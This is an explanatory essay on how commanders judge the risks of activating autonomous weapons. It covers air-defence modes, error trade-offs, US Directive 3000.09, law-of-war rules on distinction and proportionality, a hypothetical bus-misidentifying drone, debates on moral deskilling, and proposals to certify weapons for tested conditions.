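# Prudence and risk in a commander's decision to use autonomous weapons

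## What a commander decides when an autonomous weapon is switched on

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Most are guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Newer ones include drones that circle over an area until their sensors pick out a target. Activating a weapon means putting it into a mode in which it can engage without a further order. The officer who orders activation accepts in advance engagements that nobody will choose individually, and so has to judge how well the weapon will handle situations that have not yet arisen.

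Suppose a warship is off a hostile coast where intelligence officers think the enemy has anti-ship missiles. A civil air route passes overhead, and friendly aircraft are returning from a strike, some with damaged radios. The commander must choose between two modes for the ship's air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it tracks objects and proposes engagements but fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it. A radar mounted 20 metres up cannot detect a missile flying five metres above the sea until the missile comes over the horizon, about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives some 90 seconds later. In that time the crew must notice the track, decide what it is and fire, leaving a margin in case the first interceptor misses. The commander of a missile battery guarding an airfield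 faces the same choice; the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, for example, has both modes.

### The settings, and what they leave to the machine

The mode is only one of the things that a commander settles at activation. Depending on the weapon, the others can include:

- the type of target, expressed in properties that a sensor can measure, such as speed, height, heading, radar return or the lack of a reply from a friendly transponder;
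- the area, which may be a sector, a range or a band of heights, perhaps with a corridor left out for civil traffic;
- the duration, from a few minutes during an expected raid to a whole watch or longer;
- the number of engagements allowed before the weapon must stop, which in practice may simply be the number of rounds loaded;
- the means of recall: a hold-fire switch, a data link to a munition in flight, or nothing at all once it has left the launcher.

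Some weapons offer few of these settings, so the commander must limit them mainly by choosing where and when to use them. Within the limits, the machine determines which objects fit the target description, when to fire and in what order. The description is a weak point because the software works from a list of measured properties. A captain may intend to target only anti-ship missiles, but anything that shares those properties becomes a target, even if it is not a missile.

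The main US policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class of target, such as one model of aircraft. So a captain who designates four tracks on the screen and lets the system time the shots is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the captain instead clears the same system to fire at anything resembling a certain missile, the weapon is autonomous, even if a sailor is ready to override it. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The classification can also depend on tactics. A missile that locks on to its target after launch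 still counts as semi-autonomous if crews fire it in a way that makes it most likely that its seeker will find only the selected target.

Software that only recommends targets belongs in a different category, because a person has to act on its output. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, though such software can form part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) notes in its annotated edition of the directive that the phrase "armed platforms", added in 2023, similarly excludes unarmed surveillance drones.

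### Two errors

A wrong engagement is an attack on something the commander did not mean to attack, such as an airliner or a friendly fighter. A missed threat is a real attack that the system or its crew fails to engage. Reducing one often increases the other, because the system has to act on incomplete evidence.

Suppose the system scores each track on how closely it resembles a missile, and fires when the score passes a threshold *t*. Missiles mostly score high and aircraft low, but the scores overlap because a damaged fighter diving for home can look like a missile on radar, and some missiles can look like aircraft. The chance of missing a missile is the share of missiles that score below *t*, and the chance of firing at an aircraft is the share of aircraft that score above it. Raising *t* makes the system miss more missiles but fire at fewer aircraft. For example, with invented figures,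 a high threshold might engage 80 of 100 missiles and 1 of 100 aircraft, and a lower one 97 missiles and 9 aircraft. No threshold would engage 97 missiles and only 1 aircraft without better evidence, such as from a better radar, a second sensor or an accurate list of who is flying where.

The choice of mode involves much the same trade-off, since a person's authorisation acts as a second filter. It prevents some wrong engagements if the person knows something that the system does not register, but it causes more missed threats whenever the person is slower than the attack. Sometimes both errors rise together, because a battery that fires at false tracks uses up interceptors and may have none left for the real missile.

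The glossary of the Department of Defense directive has a formal name for only one of the two errors. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. A missed threat falls under the broader term "failure", which covers any inability of the system to perform as intended, whether from coding errors, jamming, decoys, human mistakes or surprises on the battlefield. But the directive clearly takes missed threats into account. It says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean taking the lowest possible risk by never engaging. It sets no figure for what is acceptable.

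### Prudence

Someone has to weigh those errors against each other at a particular place and time, and the ability to do that well is traditionally called prudence. Aristotle's word for it is *phronesis*, often translated as practical wisdom. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes it as a reasoned and true disposition to act where human good and harm are at stake. He separates it from craft, which aims at a product apart from the making, whereas the end of action is acting well. Prudence also needs knowledge of particulars, which comes with experience, so he thinks young people can be good at geometry and still lack prudence. He gives the example of a man who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light. That man will do less for anyone's health than one who knows only that chicken is wholesome. An officer who has memorised a weapon's average success rate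 but cannot tell whether tonight's sea and air traffic resemble the trials is like the first man.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, applied the idea to war in the *Summa Theologiae* (second part of the second part, question 50). He considers the objection that warfare is a craft with its own rules rather than a kind of prudence. He replies that soldiering can be called a craft insofar as it has rules for using external things such as arms and horses, but that it belongs to prudence insofar as it serves the common good. To the further objection that war is a matter of courage, he answers that carrying out the fighting calls for courage but directing it calls for prudence, above all in the general. On this view, a crew can be very skilled at working the console of an air-defence system, but deciding whether protecting the ship justifies the level of danger to aircraft overhead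 also requires prudence.

Aquinas meant much more by prudence than carefulness, which is what the word usually means in English today. He divides the work of prudence into taking counsel, judging and commanding, and he makes commanding the chief act, so an officer who deliberates well but never gives the order has failed at prudence. Caution is only one of its eight parts, along with others such as memory, foresight and a readiness to learn from others. Aquinas says people can guard against evils that happen often enough for reason to grasp them, but can't take precautions against every rare, accidental one. A prudent person can still arrange matters so as to suffer less when one occurs.

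That distinction fits the settings at activation rather well. Blocking off the sector that contains the air route guards against a known danger. A short duration, a small number of rounds and a sailor at the hold-fire switch limit the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. But neither Aristotle nor Aquinas had to deal with a tool that picks its own targets, and we need evidence to determine whether experience gives an officer good judgement about such a tool.

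### Prudent risk in US Army doctrine

The US Army's 2012 manual *Mission Command* made accepting prudent risk a principle of command, and defined such risk as deliberate exposure to injury or loss when the commander judges the outcome for the mission to be "worth the cost". The 2019 edition renamed the principle "risk acceptance" and contrasted it with gambling, which means risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. By that standard, whether an order to switch a weapon to automatic is a risk or a gamble depends on what the commander knows about the weapon.

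Another Army manual, *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021), describes the working method. Units identify hazards, assess them, develop controls and make a decision, put the controls in place, and then supervise and evaluate. Two of its principles are to "accept no unnecessary risk" and to make each risk decision at the appropriate level of command, so that more senior officers decide on greater risks. To assess each hazard, staff grade its probability and severity and read the level of risk from a table.

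| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The catastrophic row covers deaths, mission failure, the loss of critical equipment and unacceptable collateral damage, so it includes both a sunken ship and a downed airliner. The table makes staff write down a judgement that they might otherwise leave vague, but it is a coarse guide to the choice of mode. Suppose a staff rates a missile hit as "occasional" in semi-automatic mode and "seldom" in automatic. Both risks come out as "high", so the table doesn't show the benefit of switching. If the staff rates the downing of an airliner in automatic mode as "unlikely", that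 risk is medium. If the correct rating is "seldom", the risk is high, and a staff with little experience of the weapon in crowded airspace can hardly tell which rating is right. The staff still needs another source for the probability estimates that the method organises.

### Directive 3000.09

US policy also limits what a commander may switch on. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Advocates and experts interviewed by Breaking Defense thought the new version clarified the old policy without adding major limits on development. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) until 3 September to update the directive. It also required a review every year after that. No revised text had come to light by early December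 2026, though one may exist, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

The best-known requirement in the Department of Defense's 2023 policy is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and no clause requires a person to approve each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless quotes an official who says the policy keeps a human "in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in the text. For an automatic mode, the required judgement can be the one made when the weapon is activated. Some supporting requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must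 make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

The directive requires realistic testing, meaning trials against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures, and analysis of unanticipated behaviour. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must test again to make sure the change has not degraded critical safety features. The military services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new trials. These measures should provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The directive contains no numerical standard, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set.

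The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. A commander who uses a weapon outside its tested conditions (the targets, terrain, weather, clutter and enemy behaviour in its trials) is relying on its robustness. A reliability figure from those trials is weak evidence of robustness.

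The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in each region or field, must use the weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval, and with the training of their operators. Test results therefore affect what a commander is permitted to do as well as what is wise, although the directive does not specify how closely the conditions of use must match those of the trials.

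Officials senior to the commander must approve an autonomous weapon twice. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Before development, the reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that testing has covered realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change in the algorithms, the intended targets or the intended environment requires a new review.

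These officials would probably never review the case of the warship off the hostile coast. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets in local defence of crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, which come in large numbers. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, so civil air traffic overhead does not trigger a review. Such weapons still go through the ordinary acquisition process and its tests, but the commander and crew must judge tonight's traffic themselves. Using the same weapon without supervision, or to hunt for targets well away from the ship, would fall outside the exemption and need specific approval.

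Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate sections on testing and human judgement. A commander who receives a weapon under a waiver should therefore still be able to ask for test results, but cannot assume that senior officials have examined them. Congress has since required the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver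 within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). This requirement also applies to any successor directive.

Some evidence shows how closely Pentagon projects follow guidance of this kind, though none of it is specific to autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, examined the department's guidelines on "Responsible AI". The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with these guidelines. The department counted 378 uses of AI at the time, and the auditors surveyed officials on 10 projects. Four of the officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously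 monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But a commander would rely on monitoring after deployment to learn that a weapon has begun to behave differently than it did in trials, so even a few answers of "don't know" are a concern.

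The order to rewrite the directive in 90 days drew objections within a week. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon on 12 June to ask whether anyone had analysed how the changes might increase the risks to US troops. His first question was how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately provoke accidents with hastily fielded systems, since the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after one bad incident. The same month, a Senate committee approved its own provisions for the next defence bill (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

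Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a new definition that would treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions but otherwise keeping them. Under the broader definition, the directive might cover some software that now only recommends targets, if that software is part of a kill chain. A commander could then be deciding whether to activate a network of sensors, software and launchers under several units, and would find it much harder to know what all of them had been tested for.

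## The case for trusting the commander's own judgement

Directive 3000.09 leaves the choice of mode largely to the officer on the spot, at least for weapons that defend a ship or a base. Some military lawyers and ethicists think that officer should make the choice. They argue that a trained commander who has taken reasonable steps to learn about the weapon and its surroundings can decide lawfully and well whether to activate it. They also argue that if something goes wrong, others should judge the decision by what the commander knew or could have known at the time.

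Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, make the legal case for this view in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They were answering a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which argued that fully autonomous weapons could not make the judgements the law of war requires and should be banned. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that software is unlikely to make these judgements in the foreseeable future, but reply that people still make them earlier, first when someone programs the weapon's limits and then when a commander decides whether a weapon with those limits suits a particular battle.

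The main legal rules are in articles 48 to 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its central rules also bind states outside it as customary law. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a crew that fires at an incoming missile is carrying out an attack. Most of the articles deal with harm to civilians on land. For combat at sea and in the air, a separate clause of article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid losses of civilian life. None of the articles sets how much danger to friendly aircraft is acceptable, so safety rules, rules of engagement and the commander's own prudence have to cover that.

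### Distinction and doubt

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military targets. Under article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank almost always qualifies, but a bridge may qualify while enemy columns are crossing it and no longer qualify once they have gone. A commander can therefore judge in advance much more safely that a weapon's targets will be military objectives if it attacks tanks or radars than if it attacks bridges.

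Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks not directed at a specific military objective. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers is still lawful where there are no civilians, if something keeps it inside that area. It arguably needs a time limit as well, since few places stay empty of civilians for long. An operator who sends the same weapon into a town commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does a commander who orders it. A commander can also break the rule with a more capable weapon. If a system's sensors can tell airliners from military aircraft, it is unlawful to use the system with those sensors switched off where airliners may be flying.

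The weapon will sometimes be unable to identify with certainty what it has found. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. Since some doubt nearly always remains in war, Schmitt and Thurnher take the rule to apply only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read the rule similarly in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of the general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant.

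For an automatic mode, someone must turn that standard into a number, like the threshold *t* for the ship's air-defence system. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the weapon should hold fire whenever a reasonable person with the same information would. They think attackers may accept more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area, so a fixed threshold can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Ideally, the commander could adjust it. They also point out that an uncrewed weapon does not have to protect itself, so its designers could make it hold fire until someone shoots at it. This does not apply to a warship's missiles, which have a crew to protect aboard the ship.

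### Proportionality and precautions

An attacker may foresee harm to civilians and still act lawfully. Articles 51 and 57 forbid such an attack only if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two, and the value of a target changes with the state of the battle. Suppose an attack on a command post would probably kill five civilians. As Schmitt and Thurnher note, the attack brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Similarly, a tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front.

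US forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian harm, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher think software could make this estimate. But the estimate alone would not show whether an attack is proportionate, because it leaves out the military advantage. They suggest that programmers could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think a limit of one civilian harmed per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If that limit is not reasonable on a particular day, and nobody can change it, the commander should not use the weapon.

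Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. A commander might have to send a surveillance drone to locate the enemy before launching an autonomous weapon, but not if the drone would probably be lost for little gain, or if it could protect more civilians elsewhere.

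Schmitt and Thurnher consider the choice of means the key to the controversy. If a weapon under human control would cause less civilian harm, with the same chance of success and no significant extra risk to its operator, the law forbids using the autonomous one. By the same rule, the warship's captain must stay in semi-automatic mode if the crew can stop the missiles just as reliably that way and automatic mode puts airliners in more danger. If people are too slow to stop a missile that arrives 90 seconds after it appears, automatic mode may be lawful. The captain therefore needs to know how the two modes compare, which is a factual question that takes more than legal training to answer.

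Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A captain with a hold-fire switch can still do this after activating the weapon, but a commander who launches a munition that nobody can call back has to do nearly all of the checking before launch.

### The standard of the reasonable commander

In the Sarajevo case, the ICTY judges also said that a court assessing proportionality should ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The actual number of casualties does not determine whether the attack was proportionate. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack was lawful if five deaths were not excessive relative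 to the expected military advantage.

Under strict liability, people answer for harm even if they were not at fault. A commander who studied the weapon carefully and then met a fault that no test had revealed would be as liable as one who had never read the manual. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law does not impose strict liability for civilian harm in war, but requires reasonable assessments in good faith. He points out that commanders have long had to accept some uncertainty with long-range weapons, because conditions can change between launch and impact.

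The standard covers what commanders reasonably should have known as well as what they knew, so good faith is not enough. An officer who sincerely believes that no airliners are nearby, but has not looked at the flight schedule on the desk, can still fall short. The standard does leave a lot of room for judgement, and two careful officers could reasonably make opposite decisions about the same weapon on the same night. It is easier to apply to a familiar weapon. Courts and fellow officers know roughly what a competent gunner checks before firing, but few have experience with drones that choose their own targets, so they agree less about what a competent commander would ask.

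### What the commander has to find out

Schmitt and Thurnher expect the commander to understand the weapon's physical characteristics, such as range and blast radius, and the value judgements that programmers have built into it, including the thresholds for how much doubt and civilian harm are allowed. They would judge the decision to use the weapon by how well it suits its surroundings. That depends on how many of the relevant features it can assess and how accurately, how quickly the situation is changing, and whether the thresholds make sense for that place.

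The time since anyone last adjusted the weapon is especially important. Its settings may depend on a study of when people in the area usually travel, work and sleep, and those habits can change while the weapon is in the air. As more time passes, an attack that the commander did not foresee becomes more likely, and the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable. Trumbull adds that weapons that go on learning after activation may change their behaviour without any human input, in which case the commander's test report describes an earlier version.

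States review new weapons for legality before using them, but the reviewers consider a weapon's intended use. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that proportionality and precautions generally fall outside such a review, because they depend on the circumstances of each attack. Commanders therefore cannot assume that a weapon that has passed review is right for a particular attack.

Failing to find out is not always a crime. The tribunal held that "wilfully", in the treaty's provision on attacks against civilians, covers recklessness, where a person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It does not cover ordinary negligence, where a person acts without thinking about the consequences.

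In a hypothetical case, three commanders launch the same type of drone, which tends to attack buses. The first acted reasonably, having asked for the test results and received a report that omitted the fault, with no other reason to suspect it. The second could have had an accurate report but never asked for it. This was probably a failure to take feasible precautions, but it looks negligent rather than reckless. The third was reckless, because they read about the fault and launched the drone over a busy bus route anyway, accepting the possibility of hitting a bus. A commander who suspected a fault and avoided the report so as not to know would be close to the third.

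Actual cases might be harder to classify. Under the same judgment, prosecutors must also show that the attacker knew or "should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, which sounds closer to negligence. The case concerned guns and snipers under human control, so it applies to autonomous weapons only by analogy. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference site on international crimes, suggests that even recklessness may be insufficient under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. Its comment concerns attacks on protected buildings, but if judges took the same approach to attacks on civilians, even the third commander might avoid conviction there. Armed forces that rely on commanders' judgement therefore need to punish carelessness through their own discipline, because they can't count on war-crimes courts to do it.

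### A drone that mistakes school buses

Trumbull uses an imaginary drone to show how a commander could make a dangerous weapon acceptable. The drone circles over a chosen area for a set time, looks for enemy armoured vehicles, and dives into the first one it finds. In tests it recognises 99% of armoured vehicles, but misidentifies one in ten school buses as armoured vehicles. Trumbull writes that, at first sight, endangering a bus full of children to hit a single armoured vehicle seems unacceptable.

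A commander cannot work out from the 99% figure alone how many attacks will be wrong, because that depends on how many buses the drones encounter. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 armoured vehicles and 200 school buses are in the area during the day, and that the unit launches enough drones to inspect each of them once. The drones will correctly attack about 20 armoured vehicles (99% of 20 is 19.8) and wrongly attack about 20 buses (10% of 200). When a drone reports an armoured vehicle, it will therefore be right only about half the time. No reasonable attacker would fire with that much doubt about whether the target was a school bus.

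If the unit launches the drones at night, when only five buses are in the area, the expected number of wrong attacks falls to 0.5, or one every second night on average. Buses usually park at schools at night, so Trumbull would also look up the schools' locations and program the drones to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) away. If that kept the drones away from four of the five buses, again an invented figure, the expected number would fall to 0.1.

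| Setting | Armoured vehicles | Buses | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, whole area | 20 | 200 | 19.8 | 20 | 50% |
| Night, whole area | 20 | 5 | 19.8 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Night, away from schools | 20 | 1 | 19.8 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

The drone is equally good at recognising vehicles in all three rows. The commander has reduced the danger by choosing when and where it searches. Operating at night also reduces the expected harm from a mistake, because any bus the drone hits is much less likely to have children in it.

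Halving the time in the air during the day might halve the number of buses that the drones encounter, but it would also halve the number of armoured vehicles, so about half of the attacks would still be wrong. Launching only ten drones would also limit the damage, but by day about five of them would still hit buses. A smaller munition, which Trumbull recommends for towns, does not prevent any wrong attacks, but it reduces the danger to people near a correctly identified armoured vehicle.

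The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same after dark, although a bus with a hot engine might look different to a heat sensor at night. It also assumes that the commander knows roughly how many buses are on the road. In peacetime the school timetable would be a good guide, but in a war the town might be using its school buses to evacuate families after dark. A commander who had heard about the evacuation would see that night had become the worst time to launch, while someone following a standing instruction to use the drones only at night would still launch them then.

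### Why rules cannot replace judgement

Ethicists who write about military virtue use cases like the evacuation to argue that rules and settings deal only with kinds of situation. A commander acts in a particular situation, which may have a feature that the rule-makers did not anticipate. Prudence, as Aristotle and Aquinas understood it, enables the commander to notice that feature and see that it matters.

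In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nigel Biggar, a theologian at Oxford, applies the argument to proportionality. He rejects the idea that programmers could make a weapon's attacks proportionate by setting a maximum number of civilian deaths. The acceptable risk depends on how important the objective is, whether the force could realistically use a safer method, and what political consequences the deaths would have. These things change and nobody can predict them all, so no fixed number will always be right. This objection has less force against Schmitt and Thurnher, who would allow a fixed limit only if a commander decides on each occasion whether it fits.

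People can also follow the purpose of an instruction when its wording no longer fits the situation. Biggar's example is Horatio Nelson, who disobeyed Admiral Jervis's orders at the Battle of Cape St Vincent in 1797 but acted within their spirit. When another officer complained, Jervis reportedly told him that he would forgive him too if he did the same. Biggar thinks an autonomous weapon cannot follow the spirit of its instructions in this way, so we should expect one that nobody can supervise or recall to act imprudently.

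He draws that contrast from a book published in 2018, and AI has become far better at interpreting context since then. A future weapon might well notice that families are boarding the buses. But the argument does not depend entirely on the limits of software. The commander can find out things that may never reach the weapon's sensors, such as the political consequences of a strike or the number of interceptors left for tomorrow.

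Biggar does not rule out launching such weapons, and thinks a graver threat may justify a greater risk. But he wants those who decide to consider the worst case, and to be satisfied that it is worth risking and that they could bear it if it happened. He warns that new technology encourages wishful thinking and that people tend to defer to machines. If the risk is too great, he thinks commanders should hold back even if that means defeat. Trusting their judgement therefore includes trusting them not to use a weapon when they badly want to.

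In *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, Syse and Cook (2023) pair prudence with the virtue of "good and proper storytelling". They also consider how fear can help people understand what is at stake with AI-driven weapons. Both ideas are relevant to the decision to activate an automatic mode. An officer may never have seen such a mode go wrong, but can learn from a well-told account of a crew that has. Some fear of the result may also help the officer look for the detail that makes the current situation different from an exercise.

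### Whether automation erodes the judgement it depends on

If commanders gain good judgement by making decisions, they may lose it when machines make the decisions instead. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this loss "moral deskilling". She starts from Aristotle's view that virtues develop through practice. People become honest by telling the truth, at first with guidance from an honest person, until they can see for themselves whom to tell, when and how. Virtue requires more than this skill, since a skilled person may still be unreliable or have bad motives. But people without the skill will often do the wrong thing even when they mean well.

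Soldiers learn to use force well by making decisions about whom to attack, when and how hard. Vallor expects that people who supervise autonomous weapons will use a much narrower set of skills. They may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and may be watching dozens or even hundreds of machines. She also asks how anyone could become qualified to overrule a machine. In her view, a good supervisor must have made similar decisions many times, with feedback from experts. If machines have taken over those decisions, the next generation of supervisors will have no way to get that experience.

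Vallor thinks the loss of military virtue would matter even if the machines did as well as people or better. Military virtue helps to keep soldiers within the moral community they serve and to make a lasting peace possible, and she doubts it can survive if soldiers no longer make moral choices in war. There is also a practical danger, because rules of engagement will not prevent a disaster if nobody in the chain of command has the expertise to apply them.

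Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* about software that recommends targets or plans but does not fire. They warn that officers who repeatedly defer to such software, especially under time pressure, will get used to not deliberating. The officers' judgement may weaken even while their decisions improve. The software need not have this effect, since officers can still question each recommendation. But a system in automatic mode fires without first giving them a recommendation to question, so they have no opportunity to practise their judgement in those engagements.

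The objection is serious for anyone who relies on the reasonable commander standard, which assumes an officer who already has good judgement. Today's senior officers mostly learned by choosing targets themselves, or by working under people who did. Their record is therefore not good evidence about the judgement of successors who will have used automatic modes throughout their careers.

But neither work measures loss of judgement. Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that computers have so far increased the skills of many workers and reduced those of others. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, where people reportedly treated the output as a recommendation to attack within 20 seconds or less. They use the case to show how fast such decisions have become, and deliberately make no claim about whether the officers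 lost skill.

Biggar replies to Vallor that drone pilots will be "differently skilled, not de-skilled". He argues that they need less physical courage but are less likely to let fear, pain or anger distort their judgement, and that they gain prudence as they make more decisions. This is convincing for pilots who decide on each strike from a safe distance. It does little to answer Vallor's concern about weapons that make the decision themselves, because their operators don't get the experience that pilots gain from deciding.

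A better reply is that activating the weapon is itself a decision that officers can practise. They can learn to set an area, a time limit and a threshold, predict what the weapon will do, and compare the prediction with what it did. In the drone example, an officer needs to ask how many buses are likely to be about and what would change that number, a skill that firing a gun would not necessarily teach. Ringquist and Thompson's remedy is for officers to learn planning and staff work both with and without AI, and to train specifically against relying on it too much. A navy could do the same by having crews run part of each exercise in semi-automatic mode, and by giving future captains jobs in which they select targets themselves.

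Vallor doubts that simulators have the "situational richness and moral gravity" needed to form real virtue. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* similarly warns that cadets trained with AI may learn to produce answers that look ethically correct without acquiring judgement that holds up under pressure. It recommends that the debriefing after an exercise remain the moral reference point. Feedback from real operations is often poor as well. If a ship spends a quiet night in automatic mode without firing, the captain learns very little about whether the settings were right.

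Vallor's own proposal may be the most useful guide to when the reply holds. She would automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leave people plenty of decisions to make elsewhere. She would also use AI to show soldiers the morally important features of a battlefield, or to give them feedback on their decisions. Defence against a missile that arrives in 90 seconds could qualify if crews prove too slow, and its officers could maintain their judgement through other work. A drone that circles over a road for hours will often leave time for a person to look at the target before it dives, unless the enemy has jammed the data link.

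## The case for using these weapons only where tests support it

A commander who is about to activate a weapon usually can't test it first. The commander may have minutes to decide, a short summary of trials that other people ran months earlier, and a strong wish for the weapon to work. Some lawyers, campaigners and soldiers therefore conclude that the important limits should be set beforehand, by people with time and access to the evidence. They think these people should work out where the weapon performs well enough, and that no commander should be free to use it anywhere else. Schmitt and Thurnher also accept fixed settings, but they leave the commander to judge whether the settings suit the conditions that day. On the stricter view, the commander can use that judgement only to narrow the limits.

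### Certification and lists of tested conditions

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a detailed proposal of this kind in April 2026. ARI wants Congress to require military AI systems to meet standards of robustness, oversight, verification, explainability and privacy before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each certified system would have to come with a "model card", a document that developers of commercial AI publish voluntarily. The card would describe the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, those in which they expected it to do worse, and its known failures. It would also name the environments and missions for which the system must not be used.

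ARI's main reason is that newer systems fail differently from older ones. Engineers wrote the rules that the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system follow, so they can usually trace why one fired. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and it can be wrong about something unlike those examples without indicating any uncertainty. ARI cites Project Maven, Pentagon software that picks out objects in drone and satellite images. Developers had trained Maven mainly on images of Afghanistan, and it was of little use when analysts tried to follow refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. The developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Maven only shows objects to people, and they noticed the problem, but an autonomous weapon with the same weakness might attack before anyone noticed.

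Trumbull imagines a drone that sometimes attacks school buses. If testers had flown it only by day, a commander following a strict list of tested conditions could not launch it at night until someone had checked that it made no more mistakes in the dark. The drawback is that the commander could then use the drone only by day, when the roads are full of school buses, or not at all.

The wording of the list matters too. A limit on the number of buses in the area would also rule out a launch during the evacuation, if the commander knew about it, whereas a permission to launch "at night" would not.

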